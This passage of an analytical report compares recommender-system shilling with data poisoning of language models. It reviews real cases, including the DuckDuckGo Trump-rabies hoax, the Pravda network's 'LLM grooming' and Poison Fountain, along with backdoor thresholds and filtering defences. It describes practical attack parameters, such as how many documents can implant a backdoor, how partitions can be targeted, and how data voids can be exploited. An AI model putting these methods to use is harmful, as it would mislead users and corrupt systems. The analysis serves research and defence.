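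The guarantee assumes, however, that a single document can change a model's vote, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents failed to implant their backdoor. With five partitions, 250 documents would come to about 50 per model. If the same threshold holds, the attack would fail, and the attacker would need roughly 1,250 documents to put 250 in every partition. Someone who knew how the developer assigned documents could target three of the five partitions with 750. Five partitions would therefore raise the number of documents an attacker needs three to five times, but each model would train on a fifth of the text and every answer would require running all five models. Discarding 80% of comments would raise the number needed for a comment attack just as much, without dividing the rest of the corpus.

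## Attacks seen outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, using copies of real data or models they had trained themselves. If real attackers had done what the shilling papers predicted, with similar results, those papers would be stronger evidence about language models. The public record is too thin to test the predictions properly, and many of the attacks in it worked differently from the experimental ones.

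### Shilling on real sites

The best-known case of a manipulated recommender may have been a prank. In late 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the televangelist Pat Robertson, recommended a sex manual for gay men. Amazon's software had listed the manual among items that shoppers for Robertson's book had also shopped for. *Just How Personal Can You Get?*, a blog post dated 7 December 2002, credits The Register with spotting the pairing. Amazon removed the link and investigated. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a spokeswoman said the result did not come from "hundreds of customers going to the same items".

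That suggests a few people, or one person with a script, had visited both pages repeatedly. Amazon didn't say who was responsible or how many visits there were. Yan and Van Roy call it manipulation, though perhaps without a commercial motive. The list was based on what people looked at, so whoever did it needed no fake ratings or filler items. The list was also item-based, meaning it linked items to other items, a design Lam and Riedl later recommended as the safer choice in 2004.

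In 2017, Guolei Yang, Neil Gong and Ying Cai studied this method in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. The attacker visits chosen pairs of items so that a site associates them. They reported that the attack worked on real services, including YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Live recommenders were therefore still vulnerable 15 years after the Robertson case, but an experiment can't show how often other people use the method.

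Lam and Riedl looked for shilling on their own site, MovieLens, because a long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They searched hard and found no evidence. MovieLens is a research site that doesn't sell films, so a studio had much less to gain there than at a shop. Lam and Riedl admitted that someone might be attacking their system successfully without their knowing.

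### Fake reviews and the people who read them

Other real attacks deceive people directly, without relying on an algorithm that compares users. Lam and Riedl mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotations from invented critics, and that eBay users bought good feedback from one another.

Fake reviews are much better documented than shilling. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found that Yelp's filter had flagged roughly 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. The true share of fakes could be higher or lower, since a filter can miss fakes and flag honest reviews. In earlier research, Luca estimated that an extra star on Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%. That estimate covers both honest and fake ratings, but it helps explain why owners cheat.

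Sherry He and colleagues expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon because the attacker has to buy the competitor's product. Yelp doesn't require proof that a reviewer ate at the restaurant, and Luca and Zervas found that restaurants there received more suspicious negative reviews when they faced more competition. The cost of posting seems to influence which attacks people choose, as Lam and Riedl's cost-benefit analysis would suggest.

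However, none of these studies measured how far fake reviews change a recommender's output. The reviewers whom Amazon sellers pay are real customers with their own shopping histories, so their profiles don't look like those in the average or segment attack. Shoppers may also buy a product because of its high star rating, without any recommendation. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of fake reviews on recommendations, because the recommender learns from each sale. Recommendations can also influence ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which users moved their ratings towards whatever prediction the site showed them.

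The shilling papers were right that sellers would cheat and that live recommenders were vulnerable. But no public data from a live site can confirm their figures, such as the nineteen-fold rise in recommendations that Lam and Riedl produced with 100 bots.

### Training and retrieval

Many reports about poisoned chatbots confuse two ways a web page can affect an answer. In training, the page changes the model's parameters, and the effect can last as long as the model does. In retrieval, software searches the web after the user asks a question and adds the text it finds to that prompt, without changing the parameters. If the page disappears, later searches can't retrieve it.

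Three checks help to tell whether a false claim in a model's answer came from training data or from retrieval. A page can't have affected training if it appeared after the developer finished training the model. A link to the page in the answer suggests retrieval. The best check is to turn off web search and ask again, because a false claim that came only from retrieval should then disappear.

### The false report of Donald Trump's death

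In June 2026, people who asked DuckDuckGo's search engine whether Donald Trump was dead got the false answer that he had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims to try to get them into AI models. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says that the group started in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers. One of its favourite jokes was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A post quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says that Vance infected Trump by biting him and died at the age of 205.

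A website called WKNA49 then published the joke as if it were news. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the result, promised updates and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

The false answer very likely came from retrieval rather than training. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist looks for relevant web pages, writes an answer from them and links to one or two. News sites were reporting the false answer by 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, whereas developers take months to train and release a model. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI features, and at least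 three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed. DuckDuckGo also fixed the answer quickly, which it could hardly have done by retraining, because it relies on other companies' models, such as Claude.

Some accounts nevertheless suggest that the hoax changed a model. AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the story. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a list of incidents, treats the incident as data poisoning. Counting such cases as poisoned training would greatly overstate how often training is poisoned.

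Search Assist resembles a nearest-neighbour recommender more than a pretrained model. It bases each answer on a few sources, much as Lam and Riedl's system based each prediction on 20 neighbours, so one bad source can have a large effect. Fake profiles worked best on films that few people had rated. Similarly, little on the web directly contradicted WKNA49, because honest outlets rarely report that someone has *not* died of rabies.

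The joke could still reach the training data of later models. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire, so the posts are likely to stay online. But that data would probably also include news articles explaining the hoax, which would reduce the joke's share of the text about Trump and rabies.

### Manipulating AI search answers

In another case, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking to people who asked. Nobody could train and release a model in a day, so this was not an attack on training, although Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents it as one. The trick probably worked because no genuine page ranked journalists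 by hot-dog eating.

Businesses have an interest in doing the same for their products, and marketers already offer "answer engine optimisation", which tries to get a brand into chatbots' answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the practice is functionally similar to what the poisoning groups do. It is also the closest equivalent of a push attack on today's assistants. The practice reaches people who ask ordinary questions, and a seller can check within days whether it worked.

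Governments may be trying it too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a Guardian investigation into a supposed American think tank with Israeli funding, whose website seemed intended to make chatbots argue for Israel. The site published a hundred reports, with more than half a million words in total, in nine days. Companies can keep the information their chatbots take in from the web forever and add it to their training data. This doesn't happen automatically when a chatbot retrieves a page, although the column implies that it does.

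If these reports did enter a corpus, they would add about 670,000 tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token. That is more text than Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but everything else on the web about Israel could dilute its effect. The reports also came from a single website, which a developer could easily exclude.

### The Pravda network

The longest dispute over real poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024, and that investigators later counted over 3.6 million articles from that year alone. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded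 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate when they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. In an article quoted by Pulse Z, the researchers add that most of these references were made to debunk the claim.

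The two studies used different prompts and different sets of chatbots, so both results could be right. Alyukov and colleagues argue that getting NewsGuard's result requires asking about obscure claims that credible outlets have ignored. When UTS (2025) put two of NewsGuard's claims to ChatGPT and Copilot, both chatbots called them false and linked to fact-checkers. But a test of two claims is only anecdotal evidence, and the chatbots might have improved since March.

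Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of such sites to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. The Pravda references were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly. A data void resembles a film with few honest ratings, so this finding supports Lam and Riedl's warning about obscure items, but mainly for retrieval.

Neither study settles whether the network changed a model's training. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* argues that, because AI companies reveal little about their data, the only way to spot grooming is to look for disinformation in chatbots' answers. But if the chatbot can search the web, its answers can't show whether the false claim came from training. A better test would be to turn off web search and compare open models trained before and after the network began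 to spread a claim that few other sites had repeated.

The network's size doesn't settle the matter either. If a crawler had saved all 3.6 million articles, they would equal about 0.009% of the distinct documents that Li and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues shifted pretrained models' brand preferences with an even smaller share of tokens, but they concentrated their poison on a few comparisons. The Pravda articles cover many subjects and languages, and many are probably near-copies that deduplication would remove. DFRLab found such propaganda in Common Crawl's raw archive, but that doesn't show that it passed a developer's filters or changed a model.

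The developers of *TildeOpen LLM*, a multilingual open model, removed websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and also filtered their Russian data by topic. They believed that nobody had filtered an LLM's training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before. A list of banned websites is easy to apply, but *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that one such list missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda in a set of 2,183 search results. Many of those pages were on mainstream sites. EUvsDisinfo adds that Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda sites, so the network's claims can enter corpora that exclude the sites themselves.

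Tonneau and colleagues also had language models judge the content of each page. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 out of 1. If its recall was also 73%, a filter using it would remove 73% of propaganda pages, and a propagandist could make up for the loss by publishing 3.7 times as many. The smaller models often mistook pages that only discussed a propaganda claim for pages that endorsed it, so a filter using them might also discard fact-checks.

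### Poison Fountain

Unlike the Pravda network's operators, the people behind Poison Fountain openly say they want to damage AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to its faulty text and code. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Landymore could not say how many websites had joined or whether developers could easily filter out the text.

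Zhang, Jiang and colleagues have since shown that public filters let much of this text through. But the 564 documents they found in Common Crawl, some of them from crawler traps, are far too few to make a model worse in general. The project would need to be far larger before a developer noticed any damage.

### What developers have said

The clearest known case of outsiders changing a chatbot's behaviour is Microsoft's Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016, because conversations with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Tay's behaviour changed while people were using it, so the trolls could see the results, as shillers can with a recommender system.

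Since 2025, the developers covered here have said more about poisoning research than about poisoning incidents. Anthropic helped run the 250-document study and announced in October 2025 that poisoning might be more practical than people believed, with the reservations described earlier. Microsoft followed in 2026 with its scanner for backdoored models. In describing its training data, Anthropic doesn't report how well its deduplication and classification work against a deliberate attack.

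No frontier developer appears to have confirmed that outsiders changed one of its models through pretraining, and none of the incidents described here is such a case. Several clearly involved retrieval. There is evidence that hostile text from the Pravda network and Poison Fountain reached a crawl, but none that it changed a frontier model.

### How much the absence of confirmed cases tells us

How much the absence of public reports should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to hear about a successful attack. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that someone has planted a working backdoor in a frontier model. Backdoors are easy to miss, so suppose the developer has a 20% chance of finding it and, if they do, a 25% chance of disclosing it. We would then hear about only 5% of successful attacks, and hearing of none would lower the probability from 10% to about 9.5%.

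An attack that made a popular assistant promote one brand to everyone would be easier to notice than a hidden backdoor, and outsiders could report it without the developer's help. To use invented numbers, if there were a 10% chance that such an attack had happened, and 80% of such attacks became public, hearing of none would lower that chance to about 2%. The absence of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread bias than against a hidden backdoor. A small bias on an obscure subject could also go unnoticed for years.

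Companies have good reason to keep quiet about attacks, since an announcement could embarrass them and help other attackers. A developer that finds odd behaviour may also be unable to tell whether anyone planted it. Amazon investigated the Robertson case after a strange recommendation became public, but revealed very little.

The known cases are also a biased sample. The members of r/poisonai and the hot-dog journalist wanted people to notice what they had done, and the Amazon pairing was bound to attract attention. A company that had taught an assistant to prefer its printers would try to avoid publicity.
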